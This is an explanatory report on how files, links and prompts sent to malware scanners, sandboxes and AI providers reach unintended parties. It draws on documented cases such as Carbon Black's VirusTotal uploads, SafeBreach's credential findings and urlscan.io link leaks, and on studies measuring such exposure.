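# Secondary exposure of data sent to AI providers: lessons from malware-scanning services

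## What happens to data after it is sent to a scanner or an AI provider?

Secondary exposure occurs when data sent to one recipient for one purpose reaches a party the sender did not have in mind. Cloud services make this easy. People send files and links to malware scanners, which look for harmful software, and they send contracts, source code and medical questions to AI providers, the companies that run AI models. The senders want an answer and think of the service as the only recipient, but the service often keeps a copy and has its own uses for it.

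Unlike a breach, secondary exposure usually involves no intruder. The service works as its operator built it, the operator has often described the arrangement in its terms, and the stranger who reads the file may be a paying customer. So there is no vulnerability to patch, and the operator may have no reason to notice that anything went wrong.

In an invented example, a purchasing clerk receives a contract as a Word file from an address that closely resembles a supplier's. Worried that it carries malware, she uploads it to a multiscanner, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines and keeps a copy. Every engine returns a clean result. A week later, she pastes the contract into a chatbot and asks which clauses let the supplier raise its prices. The contract has now gone to two companies, and perhaps many more, without anyone breaking into a system.

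### The contract in a scanner

The best-known multiscanner is VirusTotal, which Google owns. The clerk could start with a hash lookup. Her computer calculates the file's hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and sends only that, so the contract never leaves her machine. If VirusTotal already holds the same file, she gets the existing report, in the same form as if she had scanned the file. In *Is VirusTotal Safe for Private Files?*, the antivirus vendor Gridinsoft recommends searching by hash first and uploading only files that are public, sanitised or meant for sharing.

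A lookup only finds files that someone has uploaded before. These probably include malware emailed to thousands of people, but not a contract drawn up for one customer. Changing a single character in a file also gives it a different hash, so the lookup won't match it to a nearly identical file uploaded earlier. The lookup therefore tends to find nothing for the files that would be worst to upload, and the clerk, who still does not know whether the attachment is safe, uploads it.

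According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, a user can submit a file through the website, a desktop program, a browser extension or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Over 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services then examine the file, and the report lists each engine's verdict, often with the engine's name for the malware. VirusTotal shares the results with the user and with the partners whose engines examined the file, who use them to improve their products. Members of the public can also read the report, comment on it and vote on whether the file is harmful.

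Besides publishing a report, VirusTotal may share the file's contents with premium customers, who can search the stored collection by detailed criteria and download files for study. Keio University's *Appropriate Use of VirusTotal and VT4Browsers* (2021) warned the university's users that subscribers can download whatever others have uploaded. ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn't automate your VirusTotal uploads* describes the audience as some 70 vendors plus every business, anywhere in the world, that pays for premium access. VirusTotal's privacy notice for its browser extension, *Informativa sulla privacy per VT4Browsers + Google TI*, explains that the company collects everything inside a submitted file and gives the community a ciphered identifier for the submitter, so that defenders can spot patterns in who uploads what. The clerk's name is therefore not directly attached to the contract,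 but the contract itself probably names her employer on the first page.

Besides collecting antivirus verdicts, VirusTotal runs files in sandboxes, as do dedicated services such as ANY.RUN and Hybrid Analysis. A sandbox opens the file on an isolated machine and records which programs it starts, which files and settings it changes, and which network addresses it contacts. For *Private Scanning*, VirusTotal gives an average run time of seven minutes and lists screenshots, memory dumps and a recording of network traffic among the results. A screenshot might show a ransom note if the file were ransomware, but for the clerk's file it would show the first page of the contract.

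Link scanners do something similar with web addresses. They open the page, follow any redirects to the final address, record the server's response and the cookies, and take a screenshot. This can be risky because anyone who has a password-reset or document-sharing link can often use it. ReversingLabs, another scanning company, tells its users in *Privacy & Data Sharing* to remove account numbers, login tokens and personal names from links before submitting them, and not to submit internal network addresses. If the supplier had sent the clerk a sharing link instead of an attachment, the scanner could have opened the contract. If she had made the scan public, so that anyone could find its report, strangers could have found the link and opened the contract too.

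The scanner shares uploaded files deliberately, because sharing is the purpose of the service. Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* describes how VirusTotal began in 2004 as an exchange. People submit suspicious files and get back a report from many engines, and antivirus firms get new malware samples. By 2016 some companies were taking the data without giving anything back, so VirusTotal required scanning companies to integrate their own engines into the service.

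Suppose a hospital uploads a new piece of malware to a scanner, and only four engines recognise it. The scanner shares the file with the makers of the other engines, who can then teach their products to detect it, so the next hospital's antivirus stops the attack. This depends on sharing files before anyone knows whether they are harmful, because the most valuable samples are the ones most engines miss. A confidential contract and new malware can both get a clean result, so the result does little to distinguish them.

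Google makes the uploader responsible for deciding which files can be shared. Under Google Cloud's *SecOps Service Specific Terms*, which cover VirusTotal's free users as well as its customers, the uploader agrees to submit only content that she wishes to share publicly, and no personal data. She grants a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use and distribute the file. She also confirms that she has the right to contribute it, which a clerk can hardly do for a document that contains her supplier's terms as well as her employer's. The definitions exclude uploaded files from "Customer Data", the category that Google's data-processing terms protect. VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service* (2021) already stated that partners receive each submission immediately.

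VirusTotal sells a private version of its service that keeps files on VirusTotal's own machines, never shows them to other customers and usually deletes them after 24 hours. The private report includes sandbox results but not the 70 antivirus verdicts that most people use the service for.

### The contract at an AI provider

When the clerk pastes the contract into a chatbot, the app sends a request to the provider's servers. The prompt is everything in that request: her question, the contract, the earlier turns of the conversation, and anything an AI agent (a model that uses tools on its own) has gathered. The model processes the prompt and returns a reply. From here on, "prompts" includes the replies unless the text separates them.

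Some of the data may reach other companies before the reply arrives. If the model uses an outside tool, such as a connected database or a search service, the company that runs the tool receives part of the request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warns developers that such companies handle the data under their own retention policies. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate results on its machines for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating work when the same text is sent again.

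OpenAI's developer documentation describes two kinds of data that the company can keep after replying to a prompt. The first is "application state", which a feature needs in order to work. An example is the conversation history in a chat app, which the user can see and delete. The second is the abuse-monitoring log, a copy of prompts that the company keeps for a set time to detect misuse, sometimes with scores from automated classifiers. When a developer uses OpenAI's basic chat interface, the company by default saves almost no application state but still keeps the prompts in the log for up to 30 days.

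Anthropic, which makes Claude, argues in connection with its most capable models that it has to keep prompts for a while, because misuse such as state-sponsored espionage or data extortion only becomes visible when its classifiers can examine many requests together. As with the scanners, everyone's data helps to catch the few attackers. The difference is that the provider examines the data itself and does not share the collection with subscribers.

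The data is examined mostly by software. For those same models, Anthropic states that none of its staff can read stored conversations by default, and that a small group of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system has flagged the content. For Google's Gemini apps, human reviewers, some from outside contractors, see part of the data, and Google (2026) asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

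Finally, the provider may use the data to train its models, which is the hardest use to reverse. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company may train its models on what consumers type or upload unless they opt out. Anthropic lets users turn off training on their consumer chats at any time. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning it off does not remove data from models that have already finished training or from training runs already under way.

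### Whose account she used

How much of this applies to the clerk depends on which account she used. The provider's general privacy policy and the user's settings govern consumer accounts, such as the free version of ChatGPT or Claude's Pro plan. If she used her own account at home, her employer has no contract with the provider covering that conversation and cannot delete it.

Business accounts come with an agreement between the provider and the employer. *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists OpenAI's business products as ChatGPT Enterprise, Business, Edu, a version for healthcare, and the API. Such an agreement gives the company more control, but OpenAI's privacy policy also allows the administrators of a business account to access its members' content. The clerk may not mind her IT department seeing a supplier contract, but she might mind it seeing a question about her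 own employment contract. Chats are also still stored. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic keeps chats in its business products so that people can continue them, until they or the organisation delete them.

When an employer uses the API, the requests come from its own software or a product it bought from another company, not from the provider's chat app. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. However, the software that sends the requests may keep its own copy of the data, which the model provider's terms do not govern.

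The fourth arrangement is access through a cloud partner, where the company handling the data can differ even within one cloud. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sorts these services by which company is the data processor, the one that handles data on the customer's behalf. Amazon is the processor for Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic is the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, which is also sold through Amazon's cloud. Google Cloud also has two versions of Claude, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic, and the managing company is the processor for each. An employer could switch between two services on the same cloud, keep the same model, and change which company holds its prompts.

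The terms that cover a user's data can differ within a single program, depending on the account used. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, falls under the consumer terms when a programmer signs in with a personal plan and under the commercial terms when she uses a company's API key.

### Sharing by design, confidentiality by promise

The main difference between the two kinds of service is that scanners share submissions by design, while AI providers promise confidentiality and then make exceptions. An ordinary scanner user gets secrecy only by paying for a reduced product. OpenAI tells developers "Your data is your data" at the top of the same documentation that describes its logs. Under its strictest arrangement, zero data retention (ZDR), approved business customers' prompts leave no stored copy once the request is complete. Even ZDR has stated exceptions, such as manual review of any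 image that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material.

Scanner users should upload only what they would be willing to publish, a strict rule but an easy one to remember. AI providers' rules are less strict but harder to learn, because the exceptions vary with the account, the model and the feature. Google's warning about Gemini comes close to the scanner rule, so the difference from scanners is less clear for consumer AI products than for business ones.

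Prompts can be exposed in five ways despite a provider's promise of confidentiality. A user may share a conversation through a public link or post, where people she never had in mind find it. The provider may keep a copy after answering, sometimes for longer than the user expects. Employees or contractors may read prompts that automated systems have flagged for safety review. A model trained on prompts can memorise specific passages and become able to reproduce them, possibly for another user. Courts, police or the other side in a lawsuit can compel a provider to preserve prompts or hand them over.

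## How did files uploaded for scanning reach outsiders?

The clerk in the example knew that she had uploaded a contract. In several of the best-documented cases, however, security software uploaded files automatically, and the owners sometimes learned about it from a stranger.

### Software that uploads whatever it has not seen

In August 2017 the American security consultancy DirectDefense accused Cb Response, a product from the security company Carbon Black, of leaking customers' secrets. Cb Response recorded activity on a business's computers so that investigators could later work out what an attacker had done.

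According to DirectDefense's *Harvesting Cb Response Data Leaks for fun and profit*, Cb Response calculated the hash of each new file and looked it up in Carbon Black's cloud. If Carbon Black already had a score for the file, it returned the score. Otherwise, it requested the file and sent it to a multiscanner. DirectDefense did not name the multiscanner, but the journalist Brian Krebs identified it as VirusTotal (Krebs on Security, 2017). Paying VirusTotal customers could then download the file.

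This did little harm when the new file was a Windows update, since Microsoft gives the same file to everyone. But every time a programmer compiles her code, she creates a file that nobody has seen before, so the hash lookup fails and the file is uploaded. Such programs can contain passwords. For example, Adrian Sanabria, a co-founder of the firm Savage Security, wrote in a comment on Krebs on Security that a company's internal program for managing customer records may well contain the user name and password for its database, because companies take shortcuts with software that outsiders don't normally see.

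In mid-2016, DirectDefense was investigating a possible breach at a customer. While studying suspected malware with the multiscanner's paid analyst tools, its staff came across internal programs from a large maker of telecommunications equipment that had nothing to do with the customer. They traced the uploader's identifier to Carbon Black. Hundreds of thousands of files, terabytes in all, had been uploaded under that identifier. The staff downloaded about 100 of them and did the same a few times over the following months.

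Even these small samples contained sensitive data. A streaming company's programs, which arrived about every ten seconds, held credentials for its Amazon cloud account, administrator credentials for its single sign-on system, and keys for the Google and Apple app stores. A social media company's scripts contained cloud keys, user names and passwords. A financial company's files included its financial models and keys to customers' financial data. DirectDefense told the companies. Its president, Jim Broome, said most customers were shocked to hear where their data had gone, as Lemos (2017) reported in *Carbon Black EDR Service Exposing Customer Data Through Cloud Scanning*.

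DirectDefense acknowledged that it had found secrets in programs and scripts but not in documents or PDFs, and that its search method might explain why so many of the files came from developers' machines. It also had no evidence that a criminal had used any of the keys. But the risk was more than theoretical, because a subscriber looking for something else had read the files.

Carbon Black replied the same day that the uploads were a feature. The Register's *Carbon Black denies its IT security guard system oozes customer secrets* (2017) quotes its co-founder Michael Viscuso as saying that sharing with VirusTotal was optional and off by default, and that customers could turn it on for only some groups of computers. Customers had to opt in twice, he said in Dark Reading's *Carbon Black Refutes Claims of Flaw in its EDR Product*, and Carbon Black advised them not to share programs related to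 sensitive applications. SecurityWeek's *Dubious Report Highlights Known Risks of Cloud-Based Multiscanners* reproduces the warning customers saw, under which VirusTotal's terms alone governed the uploaded files and Carbon Black took no responsibility for what VirusTotal did with them.

In CyberScoop's *PR fight ensues after claims of leaked Carbon Black data*, Viscuso added that just over half of Carbon Black's customers had turned sharing on. He said the company had asked VirusTotal a "handful" of times to take down sensitive material that a customer had uploaded by accident. DirectDefense accepted that sharing was off by default, but wrote in *Feature or Flaw, the Risk Still Exists* that Carbon Black's installation staff recommended turning it on to speed up file analysis.

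DirectDefense drew criticism in the dispute. Krebs called the affair "security by press release", partly because the consultancy had not contacted Carbon Black before publishing. DirectDefense told The Register that it had seen no need to, since it did not consider the uploads a vulnerability. Critics also pointed to a commercial motive, as DirectDefense was a partner of Cylance, a direct competitor of Carbon Black. Within hours, Cylance published a post about how well it protected its customers' privacy.

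Sanabria did not believe that DirectDefense was acting for Cylance, but he objected that it had singled out Carbon Black. Dozens of other security vendors, he wrote, either offered to send whole files to VirusTotal or did so without their customers' knowledge. This is a fair defence of Carbon Black, but it also makes the exposure look larger.

Krebs thought most people in corporate security understand what happens to files on VirusTotal, though he had seen whole email threads there, submitted along with the malware attached to them. Martin Zinaich, the information security officer for the City of Tampa, was less sure. He considered the report biased, but told SecurityWeek that neither the name VirusTotal nor Carbon Black's disclaimer would lead even a very cautious professional to think that other customers might read the files.

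Lesley Carhart, who led a security incident response team, told Krebs on Security that an attacker who could identify the files an organisation had submitted, even if only by their hashes, could learn which programs and operating systems it used. Carbon Black advised customers with sensitive systems not to share even the hashes of files on them.

The company's own review of the accusations soon found a real bug, and Carbon Black began telling customers about it the following week. On some Macs, Cb Response misclassified ordinary documents as programs. Viscuso's example, in Krebs on Security (2017), was the music player Spotify, which read a configuration file in a way that led Cb Response to classify Word, PDF and text files as unknown programs. If the customer had turned on uploads to VirusTotal, the documents went there too. O'Neill, in *Newly uncovered Carbon Black bug may have mistakenly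 sent files to VirusTotal*, reported that the bug dated from April 2017, that Carbon Black removed it on 10 August, and that it potentially affected only ten customers. Carbon Black sent those customers a list of their uploaded files and asked them which were documents. The bug was much smaller than the problem originally alleged, but it was harder to excuse because these customers had agreed to share programs and had not been warned that documents might be shared.

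### Attachments and factory plans

A similar setup in mail systems exposes different material, because those systems handle documents all day. In March 2022 Germany's federal information security agency, the BSI, warned that organisations were uploading suspicious or quarantined email attachments to VirusTotal, automatically or semi-automatically. Some of the attachments were confidential. According to ThreatDown, they included the BSI's own security warnings.

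The agency had marked those warnings under the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme of four colours that tells recipients how far they may share a document. The uploaded ones were green and amber, and neither colour allows publication. The sender trusts recipients to respect the limit, and a recipient who uploads a warning can lose its place on the distribution list. An attacker who read the warnings could learn what the defenders had noticed. ThreatDown mentions no attack that followed, so the case shows a breach of confidence and a risk of harm. ThreatDown's writer also searched for invoices on VirusTotal and got about 17,700 results. Some were malicious, but the writer thought most should not have been there.

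Industrial companies exposed more valuable documents in a similar way. In *Classified Project Files Unknowingly Leaked by Manufacturers* (2019), the cybersecurity company OTORIO described searching VirusTotal for infected project files, a type of file the Stuxnet malware had used to spread. A project file is the blueprint of an automated process and can hold the network layout, hardware settings, operators' screens and the logic that controls the machines. OTORIO found thousands of project files from dozens of companies, including some of the world's largest makers of cars, food and electronics.

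Manufacturers normally keep these files encrypted, but they need to share them with suppliers and often send them unencrypted. OTORIO concluded that outside companies' mail scanners had uploaded some of the files, and that the manufacturers' own security tools had most likely uploaded the rest. This happened because someone had connected a security tool to an online scanner without restricting what it sent, not because anyone had decided to publish the files.

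According to OTORIO, only licensed security researchers could download the files, for up to 12 months, but it doubted that a scanning service could vet every analyst in depth. In a Carrier Management report, a VirusTotal representative responded that the company screened all customers before giving them access, cut off any who abused the data, and removed files uploaded by mistake. The representative also said that researchers could not search the file base. VirusTotal told OTORIO it agreed that industrial companies were misconfiguring their connections to the service and needed to know about it.

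OTORIO's chief executive, Daniel Bren, said his team could have designed an attack on a production floor from what it had found. But the company found no document on VirusTotal that anyone had used in a cyberattack. It cited the ransomware that disrupted the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro earlier that year as an example of the damage attacks on industry can do, but did not trace that attack to an uploaded file.

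### A million passwords

In January 2022 the security company SafeBreach tested how much a criminal could collect with a VirusTotal licence that cost about €600. Its researchers gathered more than a million user names and passwords in a few days. The licence allowed searches by file content, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Explore Hacking VirusTotal to Find Stolen Credentials*. This result is hard to reconcile with VirusTotal's statement about researchers in 2019, although the statement may have referred to a more limited kind of account.

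Criminals had stolen these passwords with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from a victim's computer and sends them to the thief. Somebody had then uploaded the thief's files for scanning. In SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Hacking Offers a Supercharged Version of Google Hacking*, Tomer Bar, SafeBreach's director of security research, suggested that victims find a strange file on their own machine and upload it to be checked, not knowing that it contains their passwords. In Help Net Security's *VirusTotal Hacking*, he said the uploads could also come from researchers and hosting companies that find the files on a criminal's server, or from systems that upload everything automatically.

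One folder held data from 1,000 victims, including 44,000 Gmail passwords and 950 for PayPal. SafeBreach counted credentials for 1,300 government sites in 48 countries, including those of the American and British tax authorities.

Bar also thought that some criminals upload stolen data on purpose, to advertise. SafeBreach had found a seller who gave away 1,000 victims' data as a free sample and pointed buyers to a website and a Telegram channel offering data on 100,000 more. If he is right, this is the clearest sign of deliberate misuse in any of the VirusTotal cases. There is less evidence that criminals buy licences to harvest passwords, as SafeBreach did. SafeBreach showed that this was cheap and easy, but it did not show that any criminal had tried it. Victims would have no way of noticing, though, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

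SafeBreach asked Google to remove the files, to search for similar ones regularly, and to block uploads that contain readable passwords. Google acknowledged the message. Bar's team later repeated its searches and found almost all of the data still available. SafeBreach published its findings after waiting more than a month for Google to say what it would do. In March, Mertens (2022) confirmed the finding in *Credentials Leaks on VirusTotal*, based on his own work. That work included watching VirusTotal for files that concerned his customers. He had seen many leaked passwords there and noticed a peak in such uploads the day before he wrote.

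### Free sandboxes

VirusTotal charges its subscribers and says it screens them. Some sandboxes, however, publish each file submitted to their free service in a feed that anyone can browse without paying, and customers have to pay to keep their files private.

For three days in August 2019, the threat intelligence company Cyjax monitored public submissions to three such sandboxes. It looked only at PDFs and saved emails that the services had not marked as malicious. Most were ordinary paperwork that people had uploaded as a precaution. They included just over 200 invoices and purchase orders, and 30 CVs and professional certificates, many with identity photographs and home addresses and two with copies of passports. Cyjax also found insurance certificates, medical and legal documents, and a form from US Central Command requesting a military aircraft. The form gave the travellers' names and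 contact details, the reason for the trip and a future date. Public reports on a link scanner also led Cyjax to folders of private files.

One company, which sold a tool for administrators of Windows computers, appeared to be submitting every purchase order it received. Its customers included schools and courts. Cyjax could tell from the orders which organisations used the software and who was responsible for buying it at each. A fraudster would need little more to send a convincing false invoice. The orders exposed the customers more than the company that uploaded them, and the customers had no say in how the company scanned its mail.

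Cyjax notified the company and Central Command, and both began to investigate. Cyjax did not report that anyone had used the documents for fraud or identity theft, but it could hardly have found out, since it monitored what people submitted and not who downloaded it. The study is good evidence that a stranger could easily have obtained the files, because the researchers did so without special access.

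### VirusTotal's own customer list

People who know the service well can make the same mistake. In June 2023 a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a list of the service's customers to it. The list had about 5,600 names, according to Boyd in *Accidental VirusTotal upload is a valuable reminder to double check what you share*. It included people affiliated with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Pentagon, a dozen staff of the UK Ministry of Defence, and addresses connected with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. As far as Ducklin could tell in *Google Virus Total leaks list of spooky email addresses*, the list gave only names, email addresses and employers.

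KoDDoS's *VirusTotal Suffers a Security Incident, Data Belonging to Registered Users Leaked* quotes a Google Cloud spokesperson as saying that the company had removed the list within an hour and was reviewing its internal processes and technical controls. That was long enough for outsiders to obtain the list, which the Austrian newspaper Der Standard received, according to *Data leak exposes data of registered VirusTotal customers*. The Ministry of Defence, however, considered the data non-sensitive and the risk low, and Boyd agreed that a determined person can usually find a name and an email address anyway.

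Many of the customers on the list probably had paid access to files that other people had uploaded. A company that sent its files to VirusTotal for an antivirus check may have made them available to the intelligence services and armed forces of several countries.

### Secret files in an antivirus company's laboratory

A file can also reach strangers without leaving the company that scans it, because antivirus makers employ analysts to study what their products collect. The Russian company Kaspersky received secret American files this way in 2014. According to its own investigation report, published in November 2017, Kaspersky's antivirus program was running on a home computer in the United States, with data sharing turned on. It detected malware from the Equation Group, Kaspersky's name for a team of hackers that outside experts have linked to the NSA. The program sent a suspicious archive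 to Kaspersky, where an analyst opened it and found source code for the malware and documents with classification markings.

The analyst reported this to the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered staff to delete the archive. The company says it kept only the malware and passed nothing to anyone else.

In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen NSA material from a contractor's home computer, apparently after identifying the files through his Kaspersky software. Days later the New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence officers had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian hackers use the company's software to search for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources.

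Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy and suggested another way the files could have leaked. It said the user had switched off the antivirus program to run a tool for pirating Microsoft Office, and that the tool installed a backdoor that other people could have used to get into the computer.

Kaspersky admits that the files were uploaded and that its analyst saw documents the user did not intend to send. The evidence on whether Russian intelligence obtained the files through Kaspersky comes from anonymous officials on one side and the company's investigation of itself on the other. If the newspapers were right, a state used a security product to search customers' computers for secrets, which would be far worse than anything known to have happened through VirusTotal or the sandboxes.

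## How did scanned links expose accounts and documents?

A link can expose a private document because many websites treat the address itself as proof that the visitor may see the page. An accounting program might email a customer a link that ends in a long random string, then show the invoice to anyone who opens the link, without asking for a password. Pulse Security's *Sensitive data in URLs* (2026) explains the reasoning: nobody can guess the string, so only the person who received the email will reach the invoice, and she doesn't have to create an account. Some medical applications send documents to patients this way. File-sharing services such as Dropbox and shared chatbot conversations also use such links.

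*LEAKYLINKS*, a 2026 study of link scanners by Mustafa, Rautenstrauch and colleagues, describes two ways such a link can work. Sometimes the random string identifies a document, and the server returns it to anyone who presents the string. In other cases, opening the link logs the visitor in. The website checks the string, stores a cookie in the visitor's browser and redirects to a page such as the user's profile, whose address contains no secret. A password-reset link exposes even more, because anyone who opens it can choose the new password.

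This protection depends on the address staying between the sender and the recipient, but email security tools often pass it on. Mustafa and colleagues give the example of an airline that emails a boarding pass link to a traveller's work address. Her employer's mail filter sends the link to a scanner to check that it is safe. If the scan is public, anyone who watches the scanner's list of recent scans can open the boarding pass without having to guess the random string in the link, however long it is.

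### Private links on urlscan.io

The link scanner urlscan.io lets anyone search its past public scans without an account. Each result includes a screenshot, the full submitted address and the page's code. According to urlscan.io's guide, *Scan Visibility Best Practices* (2022), users can instead make a scan "unlisted", so that only customers of its paid platform can find it, or "private", so that only the submitter and their team can. urlscan.io says it admits only vetted researchers and reputable companies to the paid platform.

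In February 2022 GitHub, which hosts software projects, told some customers that an automated process had mistakenly sent urlscan.io links to websites they had published from private projects. The public scan results showed each project's name and its owner's username. According to GitHub's notice, quoted in Positive Security's *urlscan.io's SOAR spot* (2022), a stranger could have seen a result only by viewing urlscan.io's front page within about 30 seconds of the scan or by running a search that returned it. GitHub limited the process to public sites and asked for the data to be deleted.

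Positive Security, a security company, reasoned that if GitHub could make this mistake, other organisations could too. It searched urlscan.io and found a page for resetting an Instagram password and another for setting the first password on an NBC News account. It also found contracts awaiting signature, shared Google Drive documents, PayPal invoices, Zoom invitations to court hearings and a working VirusTotal API key.

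The scan results showed whether a program had submitted a link, but not which program. To find out, Positive Security emailed 23 people in July 2022 whose addresses it had found in automated scans, and ended each email with a unique test link. Nine of the links appeared in public scans on urlscan.io, most of them immediately after the email was sent. The next day it emailed another 24 people, and 12 of those links appeared. Positive Security wrote only to people whose links had already leaked, so the tests don't show how common such leaks are among companies in general. They do show that links sent to some of these people were still being leaked automatically.

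An attacker could therefore also cause new links to be exposed. He could request a password reset for a victim's account, wait for her employer's mail filter to submit the emailed link to urlscan.io, copy the link from there and choose a new password. She would not need to click anything. To find victims, he would need only their email addresses, which urlscan.io's public results often contained because unsubscribe links had leaked. Positive Security described this attack but did not report seeing anyone use it.

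Many of the automated scans came from products that let security teams script routine work, such as checking every link in incoming mail. Who could see a scan depended on settings in the script's command, the product's connection to urlscan.io, and the urlscan.io account. urlscan.io traced many of the submissions to XSOAR, a product from Palo Alto Networks. Because of a bug in XSOAR's urlscan.io add-on, a new option that overrode the other settings defaulted to "public", so a customer who had chosen private scans could get public ones. This was worse than the Carbon Black case, where customers had turned sharing on themselves.

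The fix for the bug came out on 1 May 2022, two months before Positive Security's test, so the test links must have leaked through copies that nobody had updated or through other mistakes. After Positive Security sent one employee the link to their own work contract, the employer traced the leak to a misconfigured script that was still under development and paid Positive Security a reward. None of the other people and organisations that Positive Security warned replied.

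urlscan.io cooperated with the investigation and changed its service the same month. It made the visibility setting more prominent and let the owner of a team account set a maximum visibility for everyone in it. It also contacted customers who were making many public scans, and began checking whether other companies' products respected their users' choices. Anyone could take down a single scan with a report button. Finally, urlscan.io added rules that periodically delete results matching known sensitive patterns.

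Rules like these take effect only after a result is published. Apple had already asked urlscan.io to exclude its domains, and nearly all the old results for Apple had disappeared. But Positive Security kept watching and found that new ones sometimes appeared and stayed up for around ten minutes, which is long enough for a program that checks the list continuously to find them.

urlscan.io still encourages people to make scans public or unlisted where they can, because other defenders learn about new threats that way. Positive Security thought that its prices and usage limits also pushed customers towards public scans. Other scanners have similar incentives: Cloudflare's *Scan limits* gives free users 5,000 public scans a month and no unlisted ones. urlscan.io's chief executive, Johannes Gilger, welcomed the research, but he told the reporter of PortSwigger's *Urlscan.io API unwittingly leaks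 sensitive URLs, data* that a platform like his "will always carry the risk of unintended information disclosure".

### A false alarm about Adobe documents

Software submitted most of the links that Positive Security traced, but in April 2025 people submitted links themselves after a security product wrongly flagged ordinary documents as dangerous.

On 22 April, a machine learning model that Microsoft uses to filter email started to mistake legitimate messages for spam, especially those containing Adobe links. Microsoft said the messages resembled those from real spam attacks, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. During the two days the error lasted, the sandbox company ANY.RUN noticed a sudden rise in links to documents in Adobe's Acrobat cloud. It found that Microsoft Defender XDR, a security product for businesses, was flagging the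 documents' addresses as malicious.

People who saw the warning submitted the link to ANY.RUN to check whether the document was safe. Many of them used the free plan, which made the results and the documents public. According to BornCity's *Microsoft Defender XDR classifies Adobe Acrobat Cloud links as "malicious"*, ANY.RUN counted more than 1,700 sensitive documents in a short time, more than a thousand of which contained sensitive corporate data from hundreds of companies.

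ANY.RUN then made all these analyses private. But users kept submitting confidential Adobe documents for public analysis, so it advised everyone to use a paid licence for work. *Over 1700 Corporate Documents from Hundreds of Companies Sent for Malware Analysis* (Pandagle, 2025) quotes an ANY.RUN expert who said that false alarms were virtually impossible to eliminate and that companies should spend more on training their staff. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but ANY.RUN sells the licences it recommends, and neither piece of advice would have reached a worried employee in time. She had already checked a suspicious link before trusting it, as security training often recommends.

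All the figures come from ANY.RUN. The news reports mention no misuse of the documents and do not establish whether strangers opened any before the results became private. BornCity noted that European companies might still have had to report the exposure under data protection law if the documents contained personal data.

### How many links leak?

Positive Security's examples show that sensitive links reach public scanners, but not how many do. Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Spill*, tried to count them. Between January and April 2025 they collected 6,094,475 links from urlscan.io, VirusTotal, the sandbox Hybrid Analysis, the Wayback Machine (an archive of old web pages) and a group of paste sites, where people post text for others to read.

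The researchers first discarded links to files such as fonts and stylesheets. Then they searched the remaining links for 302 telltale terms, such as "token" and "invoice", and examined each link's length and structure. This left 832,714 candidates, of which 149,450 still opened a working page with content. A program opened each page in a browser, read its text, hidden fields and images, and compared them with a second list of 402 terms. After context checks, it flagged 12,331 potential leaks.

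| Source | How the researchers chose the links | Links collected | Potential leaks | Share of potential leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| urlscan.io | Searches by domain and keyword | 5,515,585 | 7,826 | 63.5% |
| Wayback Machine | Archived addresses from selected domains | 363,550 | 1,806 | 14.6% |
| VirusTotal | Searches of risk-prone domains | 132,919 | 1,445 | 11.7% |
| Hybrid Analysis | All 3,000 reports then public | 68,892 | 963 | 7.8% |
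| Paste sites | Live pages and archived indexes | 13,529 | 291 | 2.4% |

The three scanning services account for 10,234 of the potential leaks, or 83%. They also supplied 94% of the links, so this does not show that scanners leak more than archives do.

The figures also don't show which scanner leaks most. Dividing leaks by links gives a rate of about 0.14% for urlscan.io and 1.1% for VirusTotal, nearly eight times as high. But on VirusTotal the researchers searched only domains where sensitive links are common, such as payment, login and file-sharing sites, while on Hybrid Analysis they took everything that was public. They could search urlscan.io's history freely, while other services limited access or the number of requests, which is partly why 90% of the links came from urlscan.io. Because the links were collected in these ways, the study's overall rate of 0.2% can't be applied to links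 in general, although Ramadan and colleagues suggest what it would mean at internet scale.

The most serious finds were few, and included 26 live password-reset links, 83 API keys, and 12 open signing sessions for documents such as job offers and order contracts, which a stranger could have read or altered. Seven pages showed complete backup codes, which let someone into an account without the usual second login step. The researchers did not use any of these. To make sure that opening the links did no harm, they recreated 24 types of reset and backup-code link with their own accounts and found that a visit did not cancel them. A reset link of these types therefore still works after a scanner has opened it.

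One of the researchers checked samples of 12 to 34 flagged pages in each of eight categories to estimate how often the program was wrong. False positives ranged from 0 of 12 for signing sessions to 5 of 34 (15%) for social media and messaging. Overall, 28 of the 232 pages checked were false positives. With samples this small, the true rate in any category could plausibly be as high as 24 to 30%, but most of the flagged pages would still meet the study's definition.

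That definition is a bigger problem than the error rate. An exposed name, email address or invoice number could count as a leak, even though some websites publish names and addresses on purpose. The largest category, login data and tokens, had 5,343 pages. Its search terms included the names of tokens that websites put in ordinary forms to block forged requests. A website normally creates a new token for each visitor, so a stranger gains little from seeing one. If the hand check accepted such tokens as leaks, the total of 12,331 is too high. The 26 reset links and 12 signing sessions are therefore better evidence of danger than that total.

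Ramadan and colleagues later revisited 2,000 of the flagged links. After 75 days, 762 (38%) still opened without a login, and the researchers checked 200 by hand to see whether the pages still showed sensitive content. They notified the operators of all five sources. Urlscan.io acknowledged the report and asked for the specific patterns so it could deploy fixes. Of the 23 organisations they contacted, 11 responded. Eight of the 30 affected individuals confirmed they knew about the exposure.

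### Who opens published links?

Mustafa and colleagues used a stricter definition, looking only for personal information that somebody had meant to keep private, on pages that seemed to need a secret link or a login. They followed the public lists of six services, including urlscan.io, ANY.RUN and Hybrid Analysis, from 10 October to 1 November 2025, and visited links soon after they appeared rather than searching old scans. They left out VirusTotal because they found no public list of links there. Ramadan and colleagues had obtained VirusTotal's links through its API.

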